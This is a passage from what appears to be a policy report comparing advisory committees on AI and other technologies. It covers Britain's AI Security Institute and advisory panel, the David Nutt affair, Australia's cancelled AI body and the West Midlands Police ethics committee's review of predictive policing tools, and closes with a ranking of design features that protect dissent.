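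The same committee, renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee to match its reorganised department, published *Guardrails for growth* in November 2026. The MPs praised the institute's work but pointed out that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The MPs listed ten gaps in Britain's framework, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

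Two months earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had concluded that the government was focusing on AI's benefits for growth, although the government had taken important steps on some risks, especially to national security. The committee wanted a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. It heard about harms such as the profiling of prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and software that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause. Such harms fall outside the institute's main work.

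Both reports contain adverse advice that is franker than the AI Council's remit encouraged or the institute's allows. Seven of the 11 MPs on the business committee belong to the governing Labour party, so party loyalty did not prevent this frankness. MPs can be frank because ministers don't appoint them to committees and cannot dismiss them. But they cannot test models themselves and depend on the institute for that.

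### The Responsible AI Advisory Panel

Britain has since created another outside committee with a narrower subject, the Responsible AI Advisory Panel. It advises the Government Digital Service, which builds digital services for the public sector, on the government's own use of AI. According to the service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*, the panel has 14 external members and an independent chair, Jeni Tennison, who runs the campaign group Connected by Data. The members include a trade union's AI policy lead, a banker, the founder of the parenting website Mumsnet and two professors of AI, one of whom, Neil Lawrence, had served on the AI Council. One of the panel's goals is to provide "constructive challenge and scrutiny", and ministers attend its meetings.

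A minister who attends meetings can hear objections before officials tone them down, but members may be less willing to criticise a programme in front of the minister responsible for it. Outsiders can't tell from the published summaries which happens. The summary of the first meeting, on 2 March 2026, came out two months later and records that the minister spoke about AI's potential and about public confidence, and that the panel discussed its priorities (Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel summary minutes* (2026)).

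The June summary has more detail. The panel reviewed Gov Voice, a project to use AI voices in government call centres, and discussed AI tutors for schoolchildren and how the government tells people that it is using AI. Members stressed measuring public trust and results for users as well as efficiency, according to the Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel summary* (2026). The summary does not list any recommendations, disagreements between members or replies from the project team, so it is hard to tell whether the panel approved of what it reviewed or was worried by it.

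In the Government Digital Service's *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026), Tennison, the chair, called the panel a pilot and "not a governance body", and wrote that it cannot assure anyone that public bodies are using AI responsibly. This candour makes it harder for officials to present a meeting with the panel as a safety check. Tennison also promised a final independent report at the end of the panel's first term, which would show much better than the summaries whether members are willing to disagree in public.

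The government set up the panel to advise ministers in a department that Burnham abolished in the July reorganisation. The Government Digital Service went to the culture department, and responsibility for AI in the civil service went to the Cabinet Office. The panel's official sponsor and the ministers with the most power over its subject may therefore now be in different departments.

### The sacking of David Nutt

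The best-known British test of whether a government adviser may criticise policy in public concerned drug policy. The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs is a statutory committee dating from 1971. The home secretary must consult it before changing a drug's legal classification, and it can also give advice without being asked. In 2008 it advised the government to keep cannabis in class C, which carries the lightest penalties, but the government moved the drug up to class B.

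David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist, became the council's chairman soon afterwards. In a 2009 lecture he criticised that decision and argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than several illegal drugs, including LSD and ecstasy. When the lecture appeared in print that October, the home secretary, Alan Johnson, told him to resign. Johnson argued that Nutt could not be "both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy". Five other members of the council resigned within two weeks.

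Johnson had a point about the different roles of ministers and advisers. Ministers answer to voters and may weigh the message a law sends as well as a drug's toxicity. If the chairman of an official committee campaigns against a decision, people may struggle to tell the committee's advice from his own politics. But Nutt was arguing mostly about how harmful drugs are, which was his and the committee's area of expertise. Barring advisers from discussing the evidence once a minister has decided would silence them just when the public needs to compare the evidence with the decision.

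The council's legal status protected the institution but not its chairman. Legal status would also later fail to protect America's air pollution advisers. The council went on working under a new chairman, and Nutt set up an independent committee on drugs. In 2011 Parliament dropped the requirement that the council include people from particular fields such as medicine and chemistry. Nutt's dismissal mainly affected the rules for advisers and did not change the classification of cannabis.

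In March 2010 the British government published the *Principles of Scientific Advice to Government*. Under the principles, advisers should be free from political interference and free to communicate their advice publicly, subject to normal confidentiality, even when it appears inconsistent with government policy. The government should normally publish the advice, should not reject it before publication, and should publicly explain its reasons if it decides against the advice. A minister inclined to reject a committee's advice should normally meet the chair first.

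These would create a duty to explain if they were law, but they are not. Under the Ministerial Code, ministers should have regard to them, and the prime minister decides what happens to a minister who doesn't. One clause also says that the government and its advisers should not act to undermine mutual trust. Scientists objected to similar wording in the draft because a minister could use it to justify another dismissal like Nutt's.

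The principles cover scientific advisory committees and other independent scientific advice, but not government employees who give scientific advice, who are covered by other codes. The AI Council would have had a good claim to the principles if it had given scientific advice. The Responsible AI Advisory Panel probably has one too, since the principles recognise that committees often include lay members, though a department could argue that a panel on good practice does not give scientific advice. The principles do not cover the staff of the AI Security Institute, who are government employees. Britain's main experts on AI risk therefore lost the one set of protections that the Nutt affair had produced when that expertise moved from a committee to an institute.

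### Matt Clifford's two jobs

In 2026 the British government had to decide how close a public adviser may get to an AI company. Matt Clifford, an investor, had designed the government's AI action plan and advised the prime minister on AI until 2025. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious research, much of it involving AI. ARIA is not an advisory committee, but Clifford was among the most influential people in British AI policy.

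Officials learned on 31 July that Clifford intended to join Anthropic. He would lead its work with governments outside North America, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*. In August they agreed that he could remain at ARIA if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and if safeguards kept ARIA's information from helping the company. The appointment became public on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan that the two roles created a "clear conflict of interest" (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

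Anthropic had said the roles would not conflict (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role*). Clifford nevertheless decided on 6 September to leave ARIA, saying he did not want the new job to distract from its work. Onwurah called this the "right" decision but said important questions remained (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). At the government's request, he stayed until 6 November while it looked for a successor.

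The science minister, Chris McDonald, set out the rules for those two months in a letter to Onwurah (McDonald, 2026). ARIA could not form partnerships with Anthropic. Clifford had to stay out of any discussion that might give the company a disproportionate benefit, and could not use his position to support its fundraising or public profile. ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on how it applied the rules.

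The restrictions were sensible for a short handover, but they are weaker evidence of how the government would have managed a permanent arrangement. Keeping Clifford out of decisions about Anthropic is straightforward, but ARIA's general choices about AI research could also help or hurt the company. The rules also left Clifford to judge whether Anthropic's public positions clashed with his duties. Onwurah had asked whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal to solve. McDonald's reply gave no example, but he asked officials to look for ways to strengthen the process.

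The conflict ended because it became public. Officials had known of it for about five weeks and considered it manageable, but Clifford resigned four days after the announcement. A committee of MPs who did not depend on the department had questioned the minister about the conflict, and it could publish its letter and the minister's reply. If the August arrangements had stayed private, nobody outside could have judged them.

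### Australia's committee that never met

Australia began with a temporary committee, the 12-member Artificial Intelligence Expert Group. Ed Husic, the industry minister, appointed it in early 2024 to advise on testing, transparency and accountability, including options for mandatory rules ("guardrails") for high-risk uses. Most members were academics, and none worked for a large AI company. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *New artificial intelligence expert group* gives the group's end date as 30 June 2024, less than five months after its first meeting.

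A permanent advisory body was supposed to follow. The 2024 budget provided A$21.6 million for the body and a reshaped National AI Centre. The department received 275 applications and had chosen 12 people by February 2025. Husic asked them for further documents. They then heard nothing for six months, according to Information Age, which drew on documents the Senate had ordered the government to release. Tim Ayres replaced Husic as minister during that time.

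In August the department asked Ayres's office for permission to tell all the applicants that the body would not go ahead. An adviser to the minister agreed that it could tell the 12 nominees but not the other applicants, who could be dealt with "on a case-by-case basis" if they asked. The selection had taken 15 months and cost A$188,337. Officials received talking points that attributed the decision to the "rapidly evolving landscape of AI" and said the information gathered would be useful in future consultations. The public found out in December, when the department answered a senator's written questions.

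The government replaced the advisory body with an AI Safety Institute inside the same industry department, with A$29.9 million in funding. A spokesperson for Ayres said a "more dynamic" approach had superseded the body and that ministers would keep consulting a wide range of experts. The institute would test systems and look for gaps in the law, so that the government would not rely "solely" on outsiders.

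This argument has some merit. A part-time committee cannot test a model, and 12 people chosen in early 2025 might have known little about the systems of 2026. But fast change is also a reason to have advisers who can raise a new danger without being asked. The department said it would instead use "targeted consultations", which let it alone decide when to seek advice and from whom.

The government had also decided not to adopt the guardrails recommended by the expert group that the permanent committee would have succeeded. The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, had urged it to pause work on the guardrails and to pass new AI laws only as a "last resort", estimating that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy. Nothing in the documents described by Information Age shows that ministers cancelled the committee to avoid its advice, and a new minister with new priorities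 is enough to explain the decision. The cancellation still let ministers avoid a public argument with their own experts about the change in policy.

Critics wanted the committee for conflicting reasons. Alex Hawke, the opposition's industry spokesman, called the decision to scrap it "a kick in the teeth" for business, because the body was meant to connect companies with government. David Pocock, an independent senator, feared the effects of "letting AI rip" and accused the government of repeating "industry lines" (Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025)). He wanted ministers to listen more to independent researchers and civil society. Ayres denied that the approach was light-touch, pointing out that existing laws cover harms from AI and that regulators enforce them. His answer addresses enforcement, but not who would tell the government that a rule was missing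 and could say so publicly if ministers disagreed.

Australia returned to committees in June 2026 with an AI Review Committee, which advises on the government's own high-risk uses of AI. Agencies do not have to follow its advice. Britain's panel and the data ethics committee that advises West Midlands Police in England also deal with the state's own use of AI. The Australian committee does not replace the body that would have advised on AI in the wider economy.

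### Institute or committee

An institute's greatest advantage is that its staff can investigate for themselves, whereas the AI Council had no laboratory. Britain's institute has full-time specialists, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with attracting leading technical talent on government pay. It can examine a model before anyone else outside the company. A developer would be unlikely to give the same access to a committee like the AI Council, which included an executive from a rival laboratory. Because the institute's testers produce their own measurements, they also depend less on what companies choose to disclose. Dependence on such disclosures was the weakness of Japan's blackout working group.

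The government is less able to tell whether the institute's experts agree with it, because their silence is weaker evidence of agreement than silence from a committee whose members know they can speak. If the institute's head of testing concluded that a planned government AI system was unsafe, and ministers went ahead with it, he or she would probably never give a public lecture saying so, as Nutt did. The Civil Service Code requires officials to carry out decisions once ministers have made them, and confidentiality rules cover what officials have learned at work. A minister would not need to sack anyone, and colleagues would have no reason to resign, as five of Nutt's did.

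However, Nutt's freedom to speak did not change the law on cannabis, while an institute in the prime minister's office may stop a bad plan before it becomes public. This is the main argument for advice from inside government, and it may well be right, but it is almost impossible to check because the public never sees the plans that ministers drop.

The institute also considers fewer questions than the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which studied bias, or the British panel, whose members include people who can describe what an AI system does to workers or callers. The institute has good reasons to concentrate on testing for biological weapons and cyberattacks, but its reports will not show what AI is doing to prisoners or job applicants.

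Britain lost fairly little when it closed the AI Council, whose remit made strong dissent unlikely. The Centre's board and the committee Australia planned but never set up were bigger losses. Each government could have had both an institute and a committee. Selecting Australia's advisers cost less than 1% of what the government then gave its institute. A small outside committee could have the right to see an institute's results, question its staff and publish its own opinion of the findings and the government's response. Some members would need security clearance, and companies might threaten to withhold their models if outsiders could see the results. Companies could carry out that threat as long as access is voluntary.

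The ten gaps the MPs listed include independent verification of safety claims and protection for whistleblowers, but none is about who should scrutinise the institute.

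## The West Midlands Police data ethics committee

Since 2019 a committee of outside volunteers has reviewed the data and AI projects of West Midlands Police, the force that covers Birmingham and the area around it. Like Australia's AI Review Committee, it judges individual projects rather than national policy. Its published minutes give its advice on each project and usually the reasons, so outsiders can see when members objected to a tool the force wanted. Britain's Responsible AI Advisory Panel, by contrast, has published only short summaries of its meetings.

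### Who appoints the committee and what it can answer

Elected police and crime commissioners oversee most English forces and hold to account the chief constables, who run operations. In the West Midlands, the commissioner's office set up the committee, appoints its members and provides its secretariat. Under the commissioner's *West Midlands Police's Ethics Committee Terms of Reference* (2019), the committee advises both the commissioner and the chief constable. The commissioner's website has listed 14 members, recruited through advertisements, alongside two of the commissioner's senior officials. The members are mostly academics in fields such as law, computer science and ethics.

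Marion Oswald, a law professor at Northumbria University, has chaired the committee from the start. In *A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI*, Oswald (2022) calls the committee's existence "precarious" because it has no legal status and a change in politics or funding could end it. The committee also cannot demand information, start an inquiry or require anyone to follow its advice.

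This embedded committee has an unusual advantage because the police build the tools, but the commissioner, whose job is to scrutinise the police, looks after the committee. A commissioner may welcome criticism that a chief constable would not. But the separation was incomplete, because the commissioner's office also oversaw funding for the National Data Analytics Solution, a project that West Midlands Police led on behalf of several forces. The Home Office funded the project, which aimed to become a central data analysis service for British policing, and gave it a further £5 million in 2019 (Thompson, 2019, *Force given another £5 million to test predictive policing technology*).

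Most proposals come from the force's own Data Analytics Lab, at any stage from an idea to a tool that is ready for use. Its staff and a senior officer submit a paper and answer questions. The committee then deliberates without them and chooses one of six answers:

- approve the project
- approve it with minor amendments
- approve it with major amendments
- reject it
- ask for more information
- for a project already in use, advise whether to continue or change course

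The chief constable makes the final decision. The committee meets in private about every three months, and the commissioner publishes most of its papers and minutes but leaves out sensitive material.

The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *EC Minutes and Advice* (2020) records a busy meeting on 1 July 2020. The lab had already dropped one project because reports of community tension turned out not to predict violence. The committee voted on the other seven:

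| Project | Advice |
| --- | --- |
| Predicting where knife crime will happen | More information |
| Predicting where serious violence will happen | More information |
| Predicting mental health incidents | More information |
| Mapping "county lines" drug networks | Approve with major amendments |
| Identifying people involved in organised exploitation | Approve with major amendments |
| Identifying modern slavery | Approve with minor amendments |
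| Predicting who will commit serious violence | Reject |

All seven votes were unanimous. The minutes do not record whether members voted simultaneously, so some may have followed their colleagues, as members of American drug panels sometimes did before 2007.

### The tool for predicting serious violence

The project team first described the rejected tool, Most Serious Violence, in the National Data Analytics Solution's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019). The tool would score everyone already known to the police on their risk of committing a first serious offence with a gun or knife in the next 24 months. The team built it from four forces' records of crimes, arrests, intelligence and organised crime groups. They left out ethnicity, gender and location to reduce bias, trained the model on data from before 2014 and tested it on data from 2015 and 2016.

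The team reported a *precision* of 54% for the West Midlands and 74% for West Yorkshire. Precision is the share of people flagged as high risk who go on to offend, so the tool would be wrong about 46 of every 100 people it flagged in the West Midlands. The team considered this acceptable because officers would use the score only as extra information, and mistakes would have "minimal impact on individual rights". The committee disagreed about the number, and a police representative later pointed out that a wrong score could lead to officers knocking on someone's door.

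The note also cited a paper by Oswald, Jamie Grace (the vice-chair) and others on "experimental proportionality", which would let public bodies try out an algorithm under controlled conditions while they gather evidence about its benefits. Oswald sat on the project's governance group. Both connections might have made it harder for the committee to say no.

Members could not check much of what the team told them. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *EC Responses and Advice* (March 2020) records that a member asked for outside legal advice on the related modern slavery tool. The team replied that the police's own lawyers had already advised and that it was unclear what a second opinion would add.

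The 54% figure was wrong because of an error in the code. A police representative interviewed for a later study said the true figure was "much, much less", and Oswald puts the tool's precision at 38% at best. In July the team told the committee that it had found inaccuracies in the earlier modelling and had radically changed the tool. Nothing in the July minutes suggests that the committee discovered the error. Like the Japanese experts who examined reactor blackouts, the committee's members depended on the people whose work they were judging, though in this case those people disclosed the problem.

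The new version would focus on the 100 people with the highest scores, and an officer would have to justify any action on grounds beyond the score. It could also help the police draw up shorter lists, for example of people under 25. Superintendent Nick Dale, who presented it, said early results were more precise than those of the force's existing way of choosing whom to prioritise. One member complained that the committee kept raising the same concerns and that the project seemed to be "pushed forward no matter what". Several others agreed. Dale replied that the project would not go ahead without the committee's consideration.

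The committee advised rejecting the project because the team had not shown how the tool would improve decisions, explained why its accuracy was good enough, or set out safeguards against unfair or coercive treatment of young people. According to the minutes, members had raised these concerns more than once before.

By November 2021 the project had paused work on the violence tool, according to the National Data Analytics Solution (2022), while the modern slavery tool had gone forward with the committee's support. According to Futurism, the police never used the violence tool and its development stopped.

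The committee deserves some credit for this outcome. The coding error had discredited the original tool, but the team wanted to continue with a new one, which the committee rejected. The police representative who described the error said the project was shelved "partly" because of the committee. A small committee without legal protection had opposed a project that its own police force was leading, published its reasons and kept its chair. But the tool was a prototype with poor results, and stopping it didn't require the police to change anything they already did. British officials would have much stronger reasons to resist advice to hold back an advanced AI model, because following it would threaten ministers' economic plans and probably a powerful company.

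The police proposed another project on serious violence after being advised to reject an earlier one. In April 2023 a chief superintendent asked the lab to look for events that lead people into serious violence, and that September the committee received a paper on the work, West Midlands Police's *Serious Violence Precursors* (2023). By then the force had a legal duty to work with other services to prevent such violence.

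### How often the police follow the advice

Nobody has calculated how often the police follow the committee's advice, because the public record doesn't consistently show what happened to each project afterwards. Two studies give a partial answer. In the earlier one, Oswald used software to sort the themes in published minutes on 18 projects reviewed between April 2019 and September 2020. The committee had not yet been able to check the effects of any tool in use.

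The later study, *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024), combined the minutes with an inspection of two of the lab's tools and 26 interviews: ten with committee members, six with police and lab staff, and ten with community representatives. Two of its authors sit on the committee, and the commissioner's office helped to recruit interviewees. Colleagues without links to the committee analysed the interviews with members and police, but many of those interviewees had reasons to think the committee's work worthwhile.

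Most of them thought so. One police representative could not recall ignoring any recommendation. Another said that the committee had confused its role and that finished tools sat unused while staff waited for its permission, which it has no power to give or refuse. A committee member complained that the lab sometimes made changes that did not address the problem.

The committee's clearest influence was on a tool that forecasts which known offenders will commit high-harm crimes in the next two years. The committee worried about the tool's use of stop-and-search records, because the police search some ethnic groups disproportionately. The lab's papers confirm that it removed records of searches that had found nothing, and a police representative said the model worked just as well without them.

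The origin of another safeguard in the same tool is less clear. The lab initially left out data on suspects who had never been charged. A committee member attributed this to the committee's advice, while someone from the lab said it had seemed "the slightly more ethical thing to do". In 2022 the lab's evaluation recommended adding the data. Committee members were still questioning the plan in June 2024, partly because it might undermine the presumption of innocence.

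The committee may have missed a more serious problem with the tool. Between September 2021 and April 2022 its precision was 38%, the same as the best figure for the violence tool that the committee had rejected. The committee received the lab's evaluation at its November 2022 meeting, but the minutes of that meeting and later ones contain no comment on the fall in precision.

The other measures made the tool look much better. It classified 92% of offenders correctly, flagged 75% of those who went on to commit high-harm crimes, and cleared 93% of those who did not. These figures are consistent if about 5% of the offenders went on to commit such crimes. Out of 1,000 offenders, the tool would then flag about 41 of the 54 who would commit a high-harm crime and about 66 of the 946 who would not, so only 38% of its flags would be correct. The overall accuracy is high mainly because most offenders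 never commit a high-harm crime and the tool clears most of them.

There are partial excuses. Offender managers made little use of the forecasts, and a rebuilt version initially did better. The study presents the episode as a sign of how hard such measures are to interpret. Members are volunteers, and some told the researchers that they relied on colleagues with technical training, so one expert who reads the figures carefully may matter more than several who don't.

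When the committee discussed a model that involved drones, some members questioned whether the police should use drones at all. A police representative said that the chief constable had already decided to use them and that the committee's job was to advise on how. One member insisted that the committee could comment on anything. Operational independence is an important principle in British policing, partly because it keeps politicians from directing investigations. But if members cannot question whether to use a technology, they cannot give the most useful kind of adverse advice.

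No rule required projects to return to the committee after the police had started using them. The committee kept a list of projects and its recommendations, but members called the list imperfect. One said there was a "tiny chance" that projects they thought had stalled were going ahead without anyone telling them.

The committee has little time and no budget, and police staff change jobs so often that members repeatedly have to rebuild working relationships. In March 2024 Oswald asked whether a senior police officer would attend future meetings, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 27.03.2024* (2024). Most community representatives the researchers interviewed did not know the committee existed.

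The police can also influence the committee's record. Lab staff can ask for corrections to the minutes, which is reasonable if the minutes contain mistakes. But one police representative described having to "go back and rewrite or not accept" the outcome of a review because of inaccurate language. The study does not report what changed, so it is unclear whether this was a correction or an attempt to soften criticism.

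Some of the committee's influence never appears in the minutes. A member of the lab said that when officers propose a weak project, staff warn them that they would not want to defend it in front of the committee. This is good evidence that a committee can improve proposals before it sees them, although it comes from the lab itself.

### Chatbots and the football fan ban

The committee lost its main supporter in the commissioner's office in 2024. Tom McNeil, who had written its terms of reference, left the committee. The commissioner's chief executive, Jonathan Jardine, became the office's senior representative, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 12.06.2024* (2024). The committee continued under a new name, the Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel.

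The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* credits the panel with improving a chatbot that answers calls to 101, the police's non-emergency number. Members wanted callers to know that they were not talking to a person, and the police agreed. A redesign also let callers bypass the chatbot. The panel advised that software for searching video evidence be used only for serious crimes, and asked for a tool for predicting high-harm stalking cases to be brought back after further work.

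The annual report makes the panel's work easier to follow, but it comes from the commissioner's office and gives no example of advice that the police turned down. It states that the commissioner and chief constable always give the advice "due consideration". Readers cannot check this without a list of recommendations and responses. The 2024 study had recommended such a public record.

The panel sees only what the police bring to it. In December 2025 West Midlands Police said it was using four machine learning models. When a member of the public asked about its AI projects, the force referred them to the panel's published papers. But officers can use general-purpose software that nobody has presented as a project. In January 2026 the chief constable told MPs that Microsoft Copilot, a commercial chatbot, had produced a false claim in the force's evidence for banning Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters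 from a match in Birmingham in November 2025. The claim was about an earlier match that never took place.

It is unclear whether the police had ever consulted the panel about Copilot. The annual report does not list Copilot among the main reviews, but it covers only the year before the ban. Even a careful review might not have prevented the mistake, because an officer still had to check the chatbot's answer. But the panel could have asked for a rule that officers disclose when they use chatbots to prepare evidence, which would have given the people deciding on the ban a reason to check that evidence more closely.

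The power to start its own reviews would help the panel with such tools, because it would not have to wait for the police to recognise that a tool raises an ethical question. The Home Office's Science and Technology Ethics Advisory Committee already has this power for scientific services for the police, according to the Home Office's *Police ethics advisory group*. The police would also have to tell the West Midlands panel which software officers use.

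The panel's future depends on decisions made outside the police force. In 2024, a plan to merge the commissioner's office with the regional mayor's failed only because the commissioner won a court case. In November 2025, the British government announced that it would abolish police and crime commissioners in 2028. Whoever takes over the commissioner's work in the West Midlands could keep the panel, but no law would require it.

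## Which design features protected dissent, and how far they carry over to AI

The police dropped a tool the West Midlands panel had opposed, even though the panel has no legal protection. Two administrations in a row dismissed all of America's air pollution advisers, who have some of the strongest legal protection anywhere. The table applies the four tests to twelve episodes from the seven cases.

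| Committee and episode | Sponsor | Pull on the sponsor | Adverse advice? | Made public? | Decision changed? | Later fate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US reactor committee, 1956 | Atomic Energy Commission | Legal duty to develop nuclear power | Yes, though it did not oppose the permit | Yes, after a commissioner disclosed it | Partly: the company promised more experiments | Became statutory in 1957 |
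| US reactor committee, 1966 | Atomic Energy Commission | Legal duty to develop nuclear power | Drafted, then held back | Only a milder letter | Barely: the Commission set up a task force | Moved to a separate regulator in 1975 |
| Japan's blackout working group, 1991–93 | Nuclear Safety Commission | Its staff came from an agency with nuclear development programmes | No | The utilities' role came out in 2012 | No | Parent commission abolished in 2012 |
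| Japan's earthquake safety panel, 2009 | Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency | Its ministry promoted nuclear power | Yes, from one member | Yes | No | Parent agency abolished in 2012 |
| US drug panels, 2010–21 | FDA | Pressure to approve drugs, and some to be cautious | Yes, in 66 of 215 votes on new drugs | Yes | Unclear: the FDA approved only 8 of the 66 within a year, but may have had doubts anyway | Far fewer meetings |
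| US air committee, 2006 | EPA | An administration that wanted to keep the limit | Yes | Yes | Yes, in 2013, after a court case | All members dismissed in 2021 and 2025 |
| EU expert group, 2018–20 | European Commission | Policy of expanding European AI | Some, after members had bargained most of it away | Final texts only | Uncertain | Mandate ended in 2020 |
| EU scientific panel, 2026 | European Commission | Policy of expanding European AI | No alert announced | Unclear for alerts | Too early to tell | Terms end in 2028 |
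| Britain's AI Council, 2019–23 | British government | Policy of expanding AI, which the Council's remit shared | Remit discouraged it | – | – | Closed in 2023 |
| Britain's drug council, 2008–09 | Home secretary | Wanted a stricter law on cannabis | Yes | Yes | No | Chairman sacked, council kept |
| Australia's planned AI body | Industry department | Hopes of economic growth from AI | Never met | – | – | Cancelled before it started |
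| West Midlands data ethics committee, 2020 | Police and crime commissioner | The police force was leading the project | Yes | Yes, in the minutes | Partly: the force shelved the tool | Continues without a legal basis |

The advice helped change the decision in three episodes (the Detroit reactor, the soot limit and the police tool), and it became public in all three. But publicity was not enough in Japan in 2009 or for the British drug council. The table also probably misses some private successes, because they leave little trace. Staff at the West Midlands lab, for example, say they talk officers out of weak projects before the committee sees them.

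Sponsors also gave way only on single products and limits, not whole programmes. The police gave up a prototype with poor results, and drug companies had individual applications turned down. No committee in the table persuaded a sponsor to slow down a technology that the sponsor was committed to expanding. The reactor advisers came closest in 1956, but the company still got its permit.

### Ten features, ranked by evidence

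This order reflects how good the evidence is, not how much each feature matters. A feature ranks high if the record lets us compare cases with and without it, and low if the argument for it rests mainly on what went wrong where it was missing.

1. Simultaneous voting. The FDA's switch in 2007 let researchers compare hundreds of meetings under the old rule and the new one. But the rule is no help if the sponsor picks compliant members or never calls a meeting.

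2. Statutory status. The current US administration has ended or suspended more than 100 committees but kept the reactor committee, which the law requires. EPA refilled its air committee and left its children's health committee, which no law requires, without members. An earlier order by Donald Trump told agencies to abolish at least a third of the committees that no law required, according to Moulton, in *Closing the door on advice*. A statute does not guarantee that a committee will have members, though, and the air committee had none for 13 months.

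3. Publication without the sponsor's consent. The reactor committee worked under both systems. A commissioner had to disclose its letter of 1956, while its criticism of the Piqua reactor in 1959 was public from the start. This protection fails when members hold back a warning before it becomes official, as they did in 1966.

4. A second audience, such as a parliament. Congress forced the 1956 letter into the open, and in 2026 Matt Clifford gave up his post at ARIA two days after a committee chair in the House of Commons questioned his move to Anthropic. The audience has to disagree with the sponsor about something, however. Japan's parliament investigated the country's nuclear advisers thoroughly only after the meltdowns.

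5. A duty to explain. A court sent the soot limit back to EPA in 2009 because the agency had not adequately answered the evidence its advisers relied on. This is one committee in one legal system. An administrator can also meet the duty easily by appointing advisers who agree with him. Britain's version is not law at all.

6. Own-initiative power. The reactor committee's unrequested letter of 1965 on steel vessels led to stricter criteria two years later. But a committee may not use the power, or may give way when it does, as the same committee did over core meltdown the following year.

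7. Recorded minority views. Most of the evidence comes from their absence. The unanimous letter of 1956 hid how widely members' confidence varied, and Thomas Metzinger had no official place to publish his red lines. Akira Ishiwata voted openly against his fellow commissioners at Japan's new regulator and went on to lead an important review, though he lost the vote. A sponsor can also use dissent as an excuse. EPA kept the soot limit unchanged in 2020 after its advisers had split.

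8. Fixed terms and limits on dismissal. There is plenty of evidence that sponsors remove advisers who lack this protection. There is almost none about how well the protection works, because no committee in the table has both had strong limits on dismissal and tested them. A patient sponsor can also wait for terms to run out, as the British government did with its data ethics board.

9. Rules on ties. Researchers have studied these more than anything else on the list, but the effects they found on drug panels were modest and inconsistent. The EU expert group provides a stronger example, since accounts from members blame industry representatives for removing the red lines. Sponsors can abuse the rules too. EPA's ban on grant holders excluded many of the leading specialists in air pollution.

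10. The committee's own staff. Japan's secretariat asked utilities to write the case against blackout protection, and Norwegian officials rewrote a commission's chapter between meetings. Both suggest that a committee should hire its own staff, but none of the cases shows a committee that did. This feature might matter more than several above it.

Sponsors that lose one way of influencing an advisory committee tend to use another. The FDA cannot hide a panel's vote, but it can choose not to hold the meeting. The EPA has to consult its air committee but can replace the members. A single protection may therefore only change how a sponsor applies pressure.

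### What studies of many committees add

Well-documented cases tend to be dramatic, so it helps to look at ordinary committees too. Feinstein and Hemel (2020), in *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies*, drew a random sample of 2,500 people from the 334,248 who served on US federal advisory committees between fiscal years 1997 and 2017. They estimated members' politics from their campaign donations, using a scale from about −2 for the most liberal donors to 2 for the most conservative. The average for all donors is zero, with a standard deviation of one.

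Advisers' politics followed the President's. The average new adviser was 0.611 points further right under a president like George W. Bush than under one like Barack Obama. That is almost the gap between Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a former chair of the Democratic National Committee, and Susan Collins, a moderate Republican senator. If advisers' scores vary as widely as other donors' do, a Bush appointee would be to the right of an Obama appointee about two times in three, compared with one in two if appointments ignored politics. Presidents therefore moved these committees a good deal toward their own politics without filling them with loyalists.

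The politics of Congress had no such effect, even on committees Congress had created. This fits what happened at EPA, where the law preserved the committee but let the administrator choose its members. It also suggests the legal requirement of "fairly balanced" membership has done little to stop presidents from choosing sympathetic advisers. Feinstein and Hemel think more specific criteria, such as a required balance of political parties, might work better.

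They also found that administrations consulted outside advisers most at agencies whose career staff leaned the other way politically. Under a Republican president, agencies with liberal staff held 14.4 more policy committee meetings a year than under a Democrat, while agencies with conservative staff held 6.8 fewer. The average was 24.1 meetings, so both differences are large, though the first estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 27.5). Conflict between the President and Congress, public criticism of the agency and tight budgets predicted little.

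One of the study's examples comes from the Pentagon in 1993. An advisory committee on women in the armed forces recommended opening combat aviation to women at once, although the head of the Air Force had told it this would be a mistake. Les Aspin, the defence secretary, had criticised the exclusion for years, and he adopted the substance of the advice within days. The committee disagreed with a general, but its advice was what its sponsor wanted to hear. A minister whose own AI testers were worried could appoint outside advisers who weren't. A busy, well-funded committee may therefore be a sign that the government is bypassing its staff.

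Officials who choose their advisers don't always get the answer they want. Christine Todd Whitman, George W. Bush's first EPA administrator, asked an advisory committee to check the career staff's case for a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water. The committee confirmed the staff's findings, and Whitman cut the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10.

The study has serious limits. It could score only 43.2% of its sample, because the donations database covers only people who have made several sizeable donations. The people it couldn't score may be less partisan, although Feinstein and Hemel suspect that many have strong views but don't give money. The study measured civil servants' politics with one survey from 2007 and 2008 and applied the result to all 21 years. It also looked only at who sat on the committees and didn't examine their advice.

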